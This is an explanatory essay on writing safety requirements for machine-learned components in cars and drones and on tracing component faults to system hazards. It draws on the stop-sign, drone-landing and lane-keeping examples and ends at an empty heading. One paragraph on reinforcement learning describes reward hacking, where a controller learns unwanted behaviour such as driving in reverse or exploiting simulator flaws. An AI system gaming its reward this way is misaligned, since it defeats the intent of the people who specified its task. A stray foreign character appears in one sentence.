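# Writing safety requirements for AI components and tracing low-level events to system hazards

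## Hazards, safety requirements and machine-learned components

Safety engineering tries to keep the risk of accidents in a technical system acceptably low. Safety engineers work out how a system could hurt people, write requirements meant to prevent that, and gather evidence that the finished system meets them. They developed these methods for machinery and electronics, and later extended them to software that programmers write line by line. Cars, aircraft, medical devices and satellites now also contain machine-learned components (ML components), whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is harder to write requirements for these components, and to trace a fault inside one to the danger it creates for the whole system.

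We can introduce the vocabulary with a simple example, a car that has to stop at stop signs. The car has a camera, a detector that finds stop signs in the camera's images, a planner that decides when to brake, and brakes. Only the detector is machine-learned. The figures for this car are illustrative.

### Harm, hazard, risk and requirement

Harm means death or injury, or serious damage to property or the environment. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. For the car, one hazard is "the car enters a junction without stopping at the stop sign". This does no harm on an empty road but may kill someone if a cyclist is crossing. The car's designers cannot control the cyclist, so they state the hazard at the boundary of the system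 they do control. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers cannot choose the direction of the wind but can prevent a release of radioactive material.

"The detector missed the sign" is one possible cause of the hazard, along with worn brakes or a bug in the planner, but it is not itself a hazard in this sense. Leveson and Thomas list confusing the two as a common mistake, because an analyst who writes a component into the hazard easily overlooks other causes of the same state. For example, the detector might find the sign but the planner might assign it to the wrong road.

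Risk combines the likelihood and severity of an accident. Kästner (2025), in the textbook chapter *Safety*, notes that rough categories such as "unlikely" and "severe" are usually enough to decide which hazards need attention first. A safety requirement states what the system must or must not do to keep that risk acceptable. The simplest way to write one is to invert the hazard, for example "the car shall stop before entering any junction where a stop sign faces it". A second kind applies when the first has failed, such as "if the car enters without stopping, it shall detect crossing traffic and brake".

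Safety in this sense is a property of the whole car, since even a bad detector cannot injure anyone by itself. A more reliable part does not always make a system safer, which Kästner illustrates with an example from Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can make a tank with thinner walls safe. The equivalent for the car might be to approach every mapped junction slowly, which lowers the risk without improving the detector.

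### From the vehicle to the detector

The requirement on the vehicle is no use to the people building the detector until somebody translates it. Suppose the car approaches at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Braking at a steady 3 m/s², it needs v²/2a = 13.9²/6, about 32 metres, to stop. One second for processing the image and building up brake pressure adds another 14 metres, for a total of 46. With a small margin, the chain looks like this:

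- Vehicle: the car shall stop before entering any junction where a stop sign faces it.
- Perception system: it shall report every stop sign facing the car by the time the car is 50 metres away.
- Detector: it shall find a stated proportion of the stop signs in images taken from 50 metres or slightly further, in all the lighting and weather in which the car may drive.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) refines a safety requirement in a similar way, using a pedestrian crossing as its example. The component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. That requirement could apply to any technology, but the requirements for the learned model are much more specific. The box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than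 the smallest box that would hold the whole person. The pedestrian's position must be within 5 pixels of the true one, and the model must detect that a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must also cope with the expected range of lighting and with any pose. The 0.93 is only an example, and the guidance doesn't derive it. A derivation matters because it would have to show how 0.93 relates to stopping a car, which is already obvious for the 50 metres.

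The performance required of the detector also depends on the rest of the system. If an independent map already records the stop signs, a missed detection is less serious, so the engineers can set less strict requirements for the detector. A human driver might also catch missed signs, but people tend to over-trust automation, and Hawkins and colleagues want the allocation of requirements to reflect that.

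Another difficulty is what they call the "semantic gap". A human driver who hears "stop at stop signs" understands much that the instruction leaves out, such as that a sign half hidden by a branch still counts and one lying in the back of a truck does not. When a machine takes over the task, engineers have to make that understanding explicit in the requirements or the data, and on open roads they have no credible way of listing all of it.

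### How a detector is trained and tested

To build the detector, people collect images of roads, draw a box around every stop sign and label it. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs agree closely with the labels. For a new image, the trained model produces candidate boxes, each with a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which the car treats a candidate as a real sign. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training examples take the place of the written specification of a conventional component. The examples are always an incomplete specification, because nobody can collect every possible image.

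A model can do very well on the images used to build it and badly on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. Developers therefore test it on images they kept out of training. Hawkins and colleagues go further by requiring three separate datasets. The developers use development data to create the model and internal test data to check it. Once they think it is ready for release, it is tested on verification data, which other people have gathered to try to make it fail. The developers must not know what the verification data contain, because they could then train the model to pass on those particular images without fixing the general weakness.

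Even a large test covers few of the conditions a system may meet. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes, at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. That gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, not counting tilted signs or a dirty lens.

Some errors come from the image itself, since a distant sign in fog may be ambiguous to anybody. Others come from the learning, where the National Academies list gaps in the training data, mistakes in the labels, and worse performance on uncommon cases. They also describe a model for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A stop-sign detector could similarly depend on a street corner, and a test set full of street corners would never reveal it. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that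 the rest of the system has to allow for this.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the detector is tested on 10,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign.

| | Detector reports a sign | Detector reports no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present (200) | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| No sign present (9,800) | 30 false positives | 9,770 true negatives |

A false negative is a sign that the detector missed, and a false positive is a report of a sign that is not there. Three common measures follow from the four counts:

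- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (180 + 9,770) / 10,000 = 99.5%.
- Precision is the share of reported signs that are real: 180 / (180 + 30) = 85.7%.
- Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds: 180 / (180 + 20) = 90%.

The detector misses one sign in ten despite its high accuracy. A detector that never reported a sign would score 98% on this test, because 98% of the images contain no sign. In its machine learning course, Google advises against using accuracy when one class is rare, and recommends recall when misses are worse than false alarms.

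Raising recall often lowers precision. Suppose the developers lower the threshold, so that the detector now misses only 10 signs but raises 120 false alarms. Recall rises to 95%, precision falls to 61%, and accuracy drops to 98.7%, even though the error that sends a car through a junction is now half as common. False alarms create a separate hazard with its own requirement, because a car that brakes hard for a sign that does not exist may be hit from behind. Choosing the threshold is therefore partly a safety decision, and the developers cannot make it well from the counts alone.

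The counts also weight every error equally. Missing a sign at 200 metres does no harm if the detector finds it at 60, but missing it all the way to the junction may be fatal. Hawkins and colleagues similarly point out that misreading a 40 mph speed limit sign as 30 matters much less than misreading it as 70.

### Working down, working up, and making the case

Analysts trace the links between components and hazards in two directions. In top-down analysis, they start from a hazard and look for its possible causes. For example, a car might fail to stop because the planner sent no brake command, perhaps because the detector missed the sign or mud covered the camera. Fault tree analysis is a top-down method that sets out these causes in a branching diagram. In bottom-up analysis, they start from a fault, such as a detector reporting nothing when the sun is low behind the sign, and trace its effects.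 Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) does this for each component in turn. Kästner calls the two directions backward and forward, and suggests interleaving them. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a process for autonomous systems with five largely top-down phases, followed by a bottom-up phase that covers errors such as missed objects and can force a revision of the earlier work. Both directions seem necessary, though even together they don't guarantee a complete list, since top-down analysis finds only the causes that come to mind and bottom-up analysis turns up many faults that prove harmless.

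The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the car, the main claim might be that the car stops at stop signs on city streets in daylight, supported by narrower claims about the detector, the planner and the brakes. Test results would support the claim about the detector only if the tested requirement follows from the hazard. Engineers therefore maintain traceability, which means recorded links between hazards, requirements, design and evidence that a reader can follow in both directions.

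### The 4+1 principles

Standards for safety-critical software differ a good deal between industries. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, argue that the same few ideas lie beneath them. They set out four principles and a fifth that applies to all the others, hence "4+1". In active form, and addressed to the developers, they are:

1. Define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards.
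2. Maintain the intent of those requirements as you break them down into more detailed ones.
3. Satisfy the requirements.
4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.
5. (The "+1".) Establish a level of confidence in all this that matches the software's contribution to the system's risk.

For the stop-sign car, principle 1 leads to the requirement that the detector report a sign by the time the car is 50 metres away. Principle 3 requires evidence that the detector does so. Under principle 4+1, that evidence must be stronger if the detector is the car's only source of information about signs than if the car also has a map of them.

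Principle 2 is less obvious, because software can meet every detailed requirement and still defeat the purpose of the original one. A detector could reach its required 90% recall by finding every sign in sunshine and missing most of those in rain. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly cite the 1993 crash of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw, where the braking software worked as specified but the specification did not suit the conditions of that landing.

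Principle 4 concerns behaviour that no requirement covers because it arises from how developers designed or built the software. Dependence on street corners would be an example, since nothing in the vehicle's requirement points to it and it exists only because of how this particular detector learned. Discovering such behaviour sometimes leads to derived requirements, which come from a design choice and can't be traced fully to higher-level requirements.

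Hawkins and colleagues also find the standards of the time weakest on these two principles. The standards called for links between requirements at different levels, but put too little emphasis on recording why the lower-level requirement preserves the intent of the higher-level one. They discussed hazard analysis of the software itself less than any other topic, because they treated safety analysis as a system-level activity.

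Machine learning makes both problems harder. Banks and Ashmore (2019) explain in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* that engineers conventionally break a high-level requirement (what the software must do) into low-level requirements (how to do it) that are precise enough to turn directly into code. A learned detector has no such written layer, and the training data take its place. Banks and Ashmore argue that this makes principles 2, 3 and 4 harder to satisfy, because nobody can specify the exact behaviour in advance, fully verify it, or predict it well enough to find every hazard. They add that monitors around the component could help, but might also cancel the benefit of using machine learning.

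The following sections address two questions. The first, from principle 2, is whether a safety requirement has to change to keep its intent when engineers assign it to a machine-learned component, and if so, how. The second, from principle 4, is how engineers can find out which system hazards a fault or unexpected behaviour deep inside the component could cause.

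## Why a high-level requirement may need to reflect its implementation

Engineers learn early that a requirement should describe what a system must do and let the designers decide how. This rule allows "the car shall stop before entering the junction" but not "the car shall use a neural network to find stop signs". A book chapter, *Requirements Engineering*, treats the rule as conventional wisdom that has been surprisingly persistent, given how long researchers have argued against it.

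The rule has lasted because it lets customers check a description of the problem without understanding the solution, and lets engineers compare rival designs against that description. It also helps safety engineers. A car may run a stop sign whether it uses cameras or radar, so a requirement taken straight from that hazard still applies if the sensors change.

### Older doubts about "what" and "how"

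Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, gave two reasons why nobody can finish a specification before starting to implement it. First, the available technology may not be able to do what the specification requires. Their example is a stack, a store from which a program always removes the most recently added item. If programmers build the stack as a fixed-size array, it can fill up, so the specification has to include a maximum depth that nobody wanted. Second, an implementation may offer a useful feature that was not in the specification. Programmers who reuse an existing pattern-matching routine for an editor's search command may find that it handles wild cards, and add wild cards to the specification.

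Swartout and Balzer's main example is a controller for a machine that sorts packages. Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, use it to test the rule. They ask whether, if every step of a development were labeled a what-step or a how-step, the work could be reordered so that all the what-steps came first. They believe this can't be done for the package sorter. They also stress that Swartout and Balzer gave plausible reasons but no proof, since a proof would have to rule out every possible ordering.

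Nuseibeh (2001), in *Weaving together requirements and architecture*, turned the observation into a way of working he called "twin peaks". Developers write requirements and design the architecture at the same time, adding detail to both but keeping the two descriptions separate. He warned that teams who finish the requirements first end up with artificially frozen documents, while those who settle the architecture first end up with systems that resist changes their users need. He bases this on experience with industrial projects and presents no measurements.

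Others kept the rule but defined the boundary differently. Zave recalls that she and Michael Jackson, who worked together on the theory of requirements, were puzzled by implementation bias, meaning design decisions that creep into a requirement. Their paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) concludes that requirements should concern only the environment, meaning the part of the world the machine is supposed to affect. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) defines a requirement as a condition on that environment. A specification is a narrower kind of requirement that gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

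Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* illustrates the difference between a requirement and a specification with a handbrake controller. The requirement is that the car release the handbrake when the engine speed physically rises, since this usually means that the driver wants to leave. The specification is that the software set one variable to "off" when another reads "up". Engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so software that meets its specification could release the brake of a parked car. Van Lamsweerde adds that the boundary between machine and world depends on the design. The driver might press a button or speak a command, or the machine might infer what the driver wants, and each option needs a different specification. A spoken command, unlike a button press, could be misheard.

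Jackson's definition of a specification fits a learned component badly. No text can free the builders of a stop-sign detector from needing to know more about roads, because they have to collect pictures of roads. In this respect, a learned component is more like a turbine blade than a program. Ladkin and Sieker quote Richard Feynman, who wrote after the Challenger accident that aircraft engine builders normally test the properties and limits of their materials before designing larger parts. The builders of the Space Shuttle's main engine designed it all at once, and then had to investigate cracks in its turbine blades on a finished engine, at great expense.

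### The argument for changing the requirement

The examples of the stack and the package sorter have little to do with safety. The argument for rewriting a safety requirement when engineers assign it to an ML component has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety requirement must be verifiable, meaning that engineers can gather evidence on whether the system meets it.
2. What that evidence can show depends on the technology.
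3. An ML component has no written low-level requirements, gives some wrong answers even when nothing is broken, and owes its error rate to data.
4. A component can therefore satisfy a requirement that leaves out errors and conditions, and still leave the hazard uncontrolled.

Verifiability matters most at the level where engineers collect test results. DO-178C, a central document on aircraft software, lists it among the properties of a good low-level requirement. But "the car shall not injure anyone" is worth writing down even though no test could confirm it, because other requirements follow from it and an argument can connect them to it. So the requirement on the whole vehicle can stay fairly abstract, as long as the requirements below it are testable and someone has explained how meeting them satisfies it.

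The same test result would mean different things for different technologies, which answers a possible objection to the second premise, that anybody can drive any car towards a thousand stop signs and count the failures. Engineers who have tested brakes at 30 and 50 km/h can say a good deal about 40, because they understand the physics. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, written by a working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, reports that a learned classifier may give a confident wrong answer to an image almost identical to one from its training set. With ordinary code, engineers can also measure how many of the program's branches their tests have exercised. The同 report finds that similar measures for neural networks, such as the share of neurons that the tests activated, are not equivalent.

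The claims in the third premise are not equally strong. The claim that machine-learned components lack low-level requirements seems sound. These components can also make errors without having a fault, but so can other sensors. Radar sometimes misses an aircraft, and engineers specified detection and false-alarm rates for sensors long before anyone trained a network. The possibility of such errors is therefore a reason to mention them in the requirement for any uncertain sensor, whether or not it uses machine learning. Dependence on training data is more specific to machine learning. If developers change the training set, the same algorithm under the same requirement will produce a different detector, and they will have no written design from which to predict where it will fail.

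I find the conclusion convincing for the requirement on the component and much less so for the requirement on the whole system.

A team could leave the vehicle's requirement unchanged and put the errors and conditions into the detector's requirement. In the aviation usage that Banks and Ashmore follow, a "high-level requirement" on software is already like the detector's requirement, because engineers write it after deciding what the software will do within the system.

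### A drone that has to know it has landed

Banks and Ashmore use the example of a fictional medium-sized drone that lands on unprepared strips. Its one-line system requirement is to detect landing on an unprepared strip.

On a normal runway, engineers would use a weight-on-wheels switch, in which the aircraft's weight moves part of the undercarriage and closes an electrical circuit. Banks and Ashmore consider the switch technically infeasible on an unprepared strip but don't explain why. Presumably a drone bouncing over ruts would open and close the circuit repeatedly, and soft ground might not push back hard enough to close it at all.

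The designers therefore combine several sensors and let a neural network interpret them. The high-level software requirement is then to classify the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed, using vertical and horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed. Nobody could have written this from the system requirement alone, because it depends on the choice of sensors and replaces a yes-or-no detection with four classes.

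The requirement is still incomplete by the standard of the argument above, because it contains no error rates. A false "landed" might lead the drone to cut its engine in mid-air, while failing to detect a landing might leave it under power on the ground. The Safety Critical Systems Club mentions an accident of the second kind, in which conventional software blocked an aircraft's thrust reversers while it was on the ground. The aircraft left the runway, and people died. Each type of error needs its own limit, as with missed signs and false alarms.

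Low-level requirements change more than high-level ones. For the switch, a low-level requirement might be "report landed once the circuit has stayed closed for half a second". A programmer can code that, and a reviewer can ask why it is half a second. The network has only its training data in place of such a requirement. Banks and Ashmore therefore take seven properties that DO-178C expects of low-level requirements, such as accuracy, consistency and traceability, and work out what the data would need to provide instead. They arrive at nine areas in which engineers need confidence.

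| Area | The data should... | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | relate to the intent of the high-level requirement | Easy to show for recorded landings. For synthetic ones, engineers must understand both the drone and the tool that generates them. |
| D2 | be free of bias | Recordings cover only some weather and ground, and a tool that generates more data from them can amplify the gap. |
| D3 | be sufficient | Variety matters as well as quantity. Sparse areas may mean restrictions on where the drone flies. |
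| D4 | be correct in form and meaning | Simple tools can check ranges and structure. Whether synthetic data match the real world is harder to check. |
| D5 | address normal and abnormal behaviour | Include landings where the altimeter reads 100 feet but every other input indicates a landing. |
| D6 | be consistent with each other | Similar readings may carry different labels. |
| D7 | conform to standards | As for conventional software. |
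| D8 | suit the computer on board | As for conventional software. |
| D9 | be verifiable | Largely as for conventional software, though direct verification may be impossible. |

The consistency problem (D6) can force engineers to change the high-level requirement after they examine the data. In a very smooth landing on wet ground, the laser reflects off the water and the altimeter reads high, while the accelerometers barely register the touchdown. The readings look like flight, but the label is "landing". Only airspeed is left to distinguish the two, and it hardly changes at touchdown. Banks and Ashmore suggest that the engineers may have to add another sensor. Since the high-level requirement lists the inputs, they would have to rewrite that too, much as the array forced a change to the stack's specification.

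Insufficient data (D3) can affect requirements at an even higher level. If the team could not record landings in some conditions, it may have to keep the drone out of those conditions until it has more data, which changes what the whole system can do. The recordings in the example also come from a light aircraft, so somebody would still need to show that its accelerations on touchdown resemble the drone's.

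Banks and Ashmore suggest that the nine areas are necessary because they cover all seven of the older properties, but they don't consider the list complete. Strictly, the mapping shows only that the new list covers the old one. The new list works better as a set of questions for reviewers than as a test that a dataset can pass.

Calling training data "requirements" also has its limits. The Safety Critical Systems Club accepts that data encode the required behaviour, but only implicitly, so customers and developers cannot review the requirements directly and somebody has to argue that the data are appropriate. Good training data can also differ from the task on purpose. Adding signs from other countries may make a detector for British road signs more robust, and developers may exaggerate the frequency of rare but important events. Anyone who read such a dataset as a literal specification would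 misjudge which signs the detector must recognise and how often those events occur.

### Concepts that nobody can define completely

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the research on this problem. One example is the word "pedestrian", which some researchers consider impossible to specify. As with stop signs, any written definition leaves some cases unclear. In *Final Report on the Impact of AI in System Engineering Choices*, written for a French project on automated road transport, Gava asks whether the word includes people in wheelchairs, and how engineers can write requirements to reduce a risk when they haven't defined the function that creates it.

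For safety, wheelchair users clearly count as pedestrians, since the car must not hit anyone. But the data also has to label them as pedestrians, and the wording of the requirement is the same whether or not it does. If the people who label the images leave wheelchair users out of the "pedestrian" class, the detector may learn to ignore wheelchair users, and its score on similarly labelled test images will not reveal the problem.

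Labels are also less stable than written definitions. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues had people label a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, people agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Web pages are probably harder to sort than pictures of people, so the figure does not apply directly to cars. But if labels act as requirements, nearly a fifth of the requirements for that task changed within a month, even though the same people did the labelling. A score measured against either set would partly reflect when the labelling took place. Kulesza and colleagues also built a tool that improved consistency by helping people structure their labelling.

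Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specification, in which engineers give up on a full definition, write down the parts they can state with confidence, and use them at several stages of development. For example, a rule for pedestrians might be that a person does not disappear from an open road between one video frame and the next. Such a rule cannot recognise a pedestrian, but it can expose some wrong answers, and developers can apply it to the training data, the tests or the running system. Salay and Czarnecki want the language for these rules to be formal, allow for uncertainty, and suit the kind of input. For camera images, it could describe a person as a jointed wireframe figure.

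Testers can work with an incomplete concept too. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests three groups of images for a pedestrian detector: those it should classify as containing a pedestrian, those it might, and those it definitely should not. The middle group lets testers allow for borderline cases while still testing the clear ones. Another approach that Shahbeigi and Hawkins report uses people as the standard. If a human driver can still recognise an object after a change to the image, the component should as well. This avoids the need for a definition, but it would not help in conditions where human drivers also fail.

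It is unclear how much partial specification is enough. Shahbeigi and Hawkins think monitoring during operation will have to cover what the specification leaves out. The method is also limited because the components that most need a specification are likely to be the ones for which nobody can write a complete one. Banks and Ashmore, citing Salay and Czarnecki, observe that if engineers could specify the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related system. The Safety Critical Systems Club similarly wants developers to justify each use of machine learning and to prefer conventional techniques where they can.

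### Rewards as requirements

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, using a reward function that developers supply to score its actions. The reward function does much of what labelled examples do in supervised learning. Unlike a dataset, it is only a few lines long and easy to read, so it might seem to solve the problem of hidden requirements.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, tried this with a simulated delivery vehicle. Their safety requirements were:

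- The vehicle reaches its destination before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, where the goods might suffer damage.
- It hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The learned controller steers the whole vehicle, so they judged that these requirements needed no further translation and passed them to the developers unchanged. This case looks like a counterexample to the argument for rewriting requirements.

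The developers still had to write a reward. The vehicle earns points for getting closer to its goal and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The reward includes none of the limits in the requirements. Its penalties imply that one collision is as bad as 100 steps in an unsafe zone, a trade-off that appears in none of the safety requirements. The published equation also has its signs reversed, so as written it rewards the vehicle for crashing. The low collision rate suggests that the actual program had the correct signs. An error like this is much easier to spot in an equation than in a large set of labelled images.

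In 1,000 trials with random starting positions, the vehicle reached its goal 60.2% of the time, hit the obstacle in 7.56% of trials and spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues judged that these results met the requirements. A separate verification team then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements.

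Chance alone can move the measured success rate by about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 trials, and by about 6 with 250. Neither 60.2% nor 57.6% therefore establishes whether the true rate is above or below 60%. The time in unsafe zones is more worrying, and the first test of it was already doubtful. The requirement limits the time on each mission, but the team compared that limit with an average. An average of 15.94 steps could include many missions that spent well over 20 steps in the danger area.

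The phrase "a probability of at least 0.6" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which starting positions count and how often each occurs, and a limit on every mission needs a test that covers every mission. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the training and test plans. It would make sense to revise the wording of the requirements at the same time.

A learned controller can also score well by doing something nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might endanger the goods it carries. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that training can exploit flaws in a simulator. It suggests evaluating the trained controller in a second, independently built simulator, though it expects this to be expensive.

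### Early commitment and neutral rules

Critics may worry that this approach commits engineers to a design too soon. If the drone team specifies its four sensor readings in a requirement on the first day, it will be reluctant to add a fifth when the wet landings cause trouble. Nuseibeh's warning about frozen documents applies here.

Ladkin and Sieker report a rule of thumb that an error in the requirements becomes 5 to 10 times more expensive to fix with each stage of development in which it goes unnoticed. By this rule, an error that gets through design and coding and is found only in testing would cost 125 to 1,000 times as much to fix as one found at the start. They point out that the rule can't be exactly right, because the result depends on how many stages one counts, but they don't doubt that errors found later cost more to fix.

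Gava's report offers a reasonable compromise in which engineers first record constraints on the choice of AI component and leave the rest of its specification for later. They need to know what kinds of sensor and AI a vehicle will use before they can look for triggering conditions, since low sun affects a camera but not radar, yet they cannot specify the component in full at that stage. Ladkin and Sieker accept that requirements and design intertwine, but still defend deriving the initial safety requirements from a hazard analysis before software development starts. The two positions are compatible if the early requirements concern the hazard and those for the component come later.

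Some design decisions are also part of the problem from the start. Ladkin and Sieker repeat Jackson's example of a zoo that has already bought a coin-operated turnstile and needs software for it. A programmer who asks whether an escalator would be better is no longer solving the customer's problem. Similarly, if a car maker has already committed to cameras, the requirements have to take the cameras' limits into account.

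Regulators have a different reason for concern, because a rule that applies equally to a switch, a conventional program and a neural network is fair to competitors and doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes. Imrie and colleagues' method preserves these advantages by keeping safety requirements neutral when engineers first allocate them to a component, then translating them for the technology. Gava's report also proposes a neutral test for automated transport, which must be at least as safe as a human driver in an equivalent situation.

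Evidence is harder to keep technology-neutral than the requirement itself. To support the same claim, a team using cameras has to test in low sun, while a team using radar has to look for conditions that confuse radar. A regulator can hold both teams to the same outcome but cannot compare their systems by running the same set of tests on each.

### Keeping the tolerable risk fixed

A more serious danger is that a team lowers the safety standard and calls this "adapting the requirement to the technology". Van Lamsweerde separates statements about how the world is, which nobody can negotiate, from statements about how it should be, which people can weaken or replace. The error rate of a trained network belongs to the first kind and the safety target to the second. When the two conflict late in a project, the team can weaken the target without any further engineering, which helps to explain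 the temptation.

The team should therefore derive the tolerable risk from the hazard and record it before anyone knows how well the component performs. The Safety Critical Systems Club treats the required performance as a system-level matter. Similarly, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each added safety function a limit on how often it may fail. In the delivery vehicle example, the 60% target came from "domain knowledge", and the trained vehicle reached 60.2%. Without a derivation, nobody outside the team can judge whether 60% was the right target.

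Suppose the hazard analysis for the drone allows one false "landed" in 100,000 flights, and the network produces one in 1,000. The team must then make up the factor of 100 elsewhere, for example by checking height independently before the engine stops. If it can't, it should choose another technology or not fly the drone. Changing the target to one in 1,000 would make the paperwork consistent but wouldn't make the drone any safer.

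Other parts of the requirement can change, as this illustrative summary for the drone shows.

| Part of the requirement | Can it change with the technology? | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | No | The accepted rate of accidents from a wrong landing status |
| Wording | Yes | "Detect landing" becomes "classify the status from four readings" |
| Types of error | Yes | A switch sticks open or closed; a network confuses a smooth landing with flight |
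| Share of the work | Yes, if another part makes up the difference | The network tolerates more errors once an independent height check exists |
| Conditions | Yes, if the operation changes to match | No landings in weather that the data do not cover |

Each change to a requirement needs a recorded reason why the new version still controls the hazard. For this purpose, Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend "satisfaction arguments", which are explanations of how the lower-level requirements together fulfil the one above. They also note that under current guidance, engineers should preserve the intent of a requirement, but the guidance has little detail on how to write a requirement for an ML component or judge whether it is good enough.

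Changes to a requirement's operating conditions need the closest scrutiny, because narrowing the conditions can weaken the requirement in a way that is easy to miss. If the training data contain no landings in heavy rain, the team can exclude heavy rain from the requirement, and the network's test results will improve. The risk stays the same only if the drone or its operator can tell when the rain is too heavy and has somewhere else to land.

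## Worked example: from leaving the lane to the accuracy of a lane detector

Banks and Ashmore's drone requirements contained no error rates. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) has numbers at every level, from the whole vehicle down to the trained model, so a reader can check whether meeting the lower requirements would satisfy the higher ones. Its example is a car that keeps itself in the middle of its lane on a US highway.

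The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lanes are 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h). Overtaking is out of scope. A camera photographs the road, and a trained detector finds the lane markings in the images. A tracker combines the markings from successive frames to estimate how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers. When the detector finds no markings, the tracker extrapolates from earlier ones.

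### From the vehicle to perception

The hazard is that the car leaves its lane unintentionally or collides with something. The system requirement is that the car's outline stays within the safe drivable area under all conditions of the operational design domain, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. Whether anyone could demonstrate such a rate is a separate problem. Shahbeigi and colleagues take their approach to risk budgets from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), where the target probability of a fatality is 10⁻⁹ per hour of driving. A limit ten times looser is plausible for lane departures because most of them don't kill anyone, but Shahbeigi and colleagues don't show this step.

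They then give the perception system two requirements:

- The error in the car's estimated sideways position shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- The tracker shall not extrapolate for more than 0.94 seconds.

Perception therefore gets just under half of the vehicle's risk budget. The 0.66 metres comes from calculating the safe drivable area, but the paper does not show the calculation. A centred car has 0.95 metres free on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres would leave 0.29 metres.

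At the next level down, 0.94 seconds becomes 94 frames, which implies a camera running at 100 frames per second. The 143 frames then last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres. The paper doesn't explain either duration. The 0.94 seconds may come from the only acceleration limit in the paper, 3 m/s². A car that can accelerate sideways at that rate needs 2 × √(0.66/3) = 0.94 seconds to shift by 0.66 metres and stop drifting. No similar calculation seems to produce the 143 frames.

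The position requirement limits the duration of a large error but not its size. It would allow an error of three metres for one second, even though a controller that reacted quickly could steer the car out of its lane in that time.

### A sentence that a bad detector could satisfy

Many engineers write requirements in EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a set of sentence patterns that link a condition to a response. Shahbeigi and colleagues start with an EARS requirement: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output the detected positions to the tracker.

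A programmer could satisfy this with code that forwards whatever the network produces. If the network places the left marking two metres from the paint, the detector has still output a detected position. If the network finds nothing, the detector has no position to output. The word "visible" is also unclear, since a driver may be able to see a faded line that the camera cannot.

An engineer can add a tolerance to an EARS sentence, but the pattern doesn't prompt for one, and a reviewer might not notice that it is missing. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore propose a template with a slot for each thing that a requirement on an ML component needs. It extends the template in FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements, designed for components that always respond to the same input in the same way. The entries in the right-hand column here are illustrative.

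| Slot | What goes in it | For the lane detector |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the operational design domain where the requirement applies | A highway in sunshine |
| Condition | What has to be true at the time | The image contains a lane marking |
| Metric | A measurable quantity tied to the output | Sideways distance between the detected and the true marking |
| Relation and acceptance criteria | The comparison and the threshold | At most 0.66 metres |
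| Input number | The number of inputs over which engineers judge the output | No violation lasting more than 143 frames |
| Probability of failure | How often the component may break the requirement | A share of the perception system's budget |
| Confidence | How certain the engineers must be | 95% |

The input number is the most useful addition. A detector that misplaces a line in a single frame does no harm, because the tracker has 99 other frames from the same second. If the detector repeats the mistake for a second and a half, the car could leave its lane.

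The confidence slot needs more work because Shahbeigi and colleagues give it two different meanings. They describe it both as how often the condition must hold, such as 90% of the time, and as the uncertainty about the requirement, including its failure probability. If a detector gets through 300 independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. The template probably needs one slot for the limit on the detector's failure rate, here 1%, and another for the strength of the evidence, here 95%. The paper leaves the details to later work.

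### Requirements on the detector

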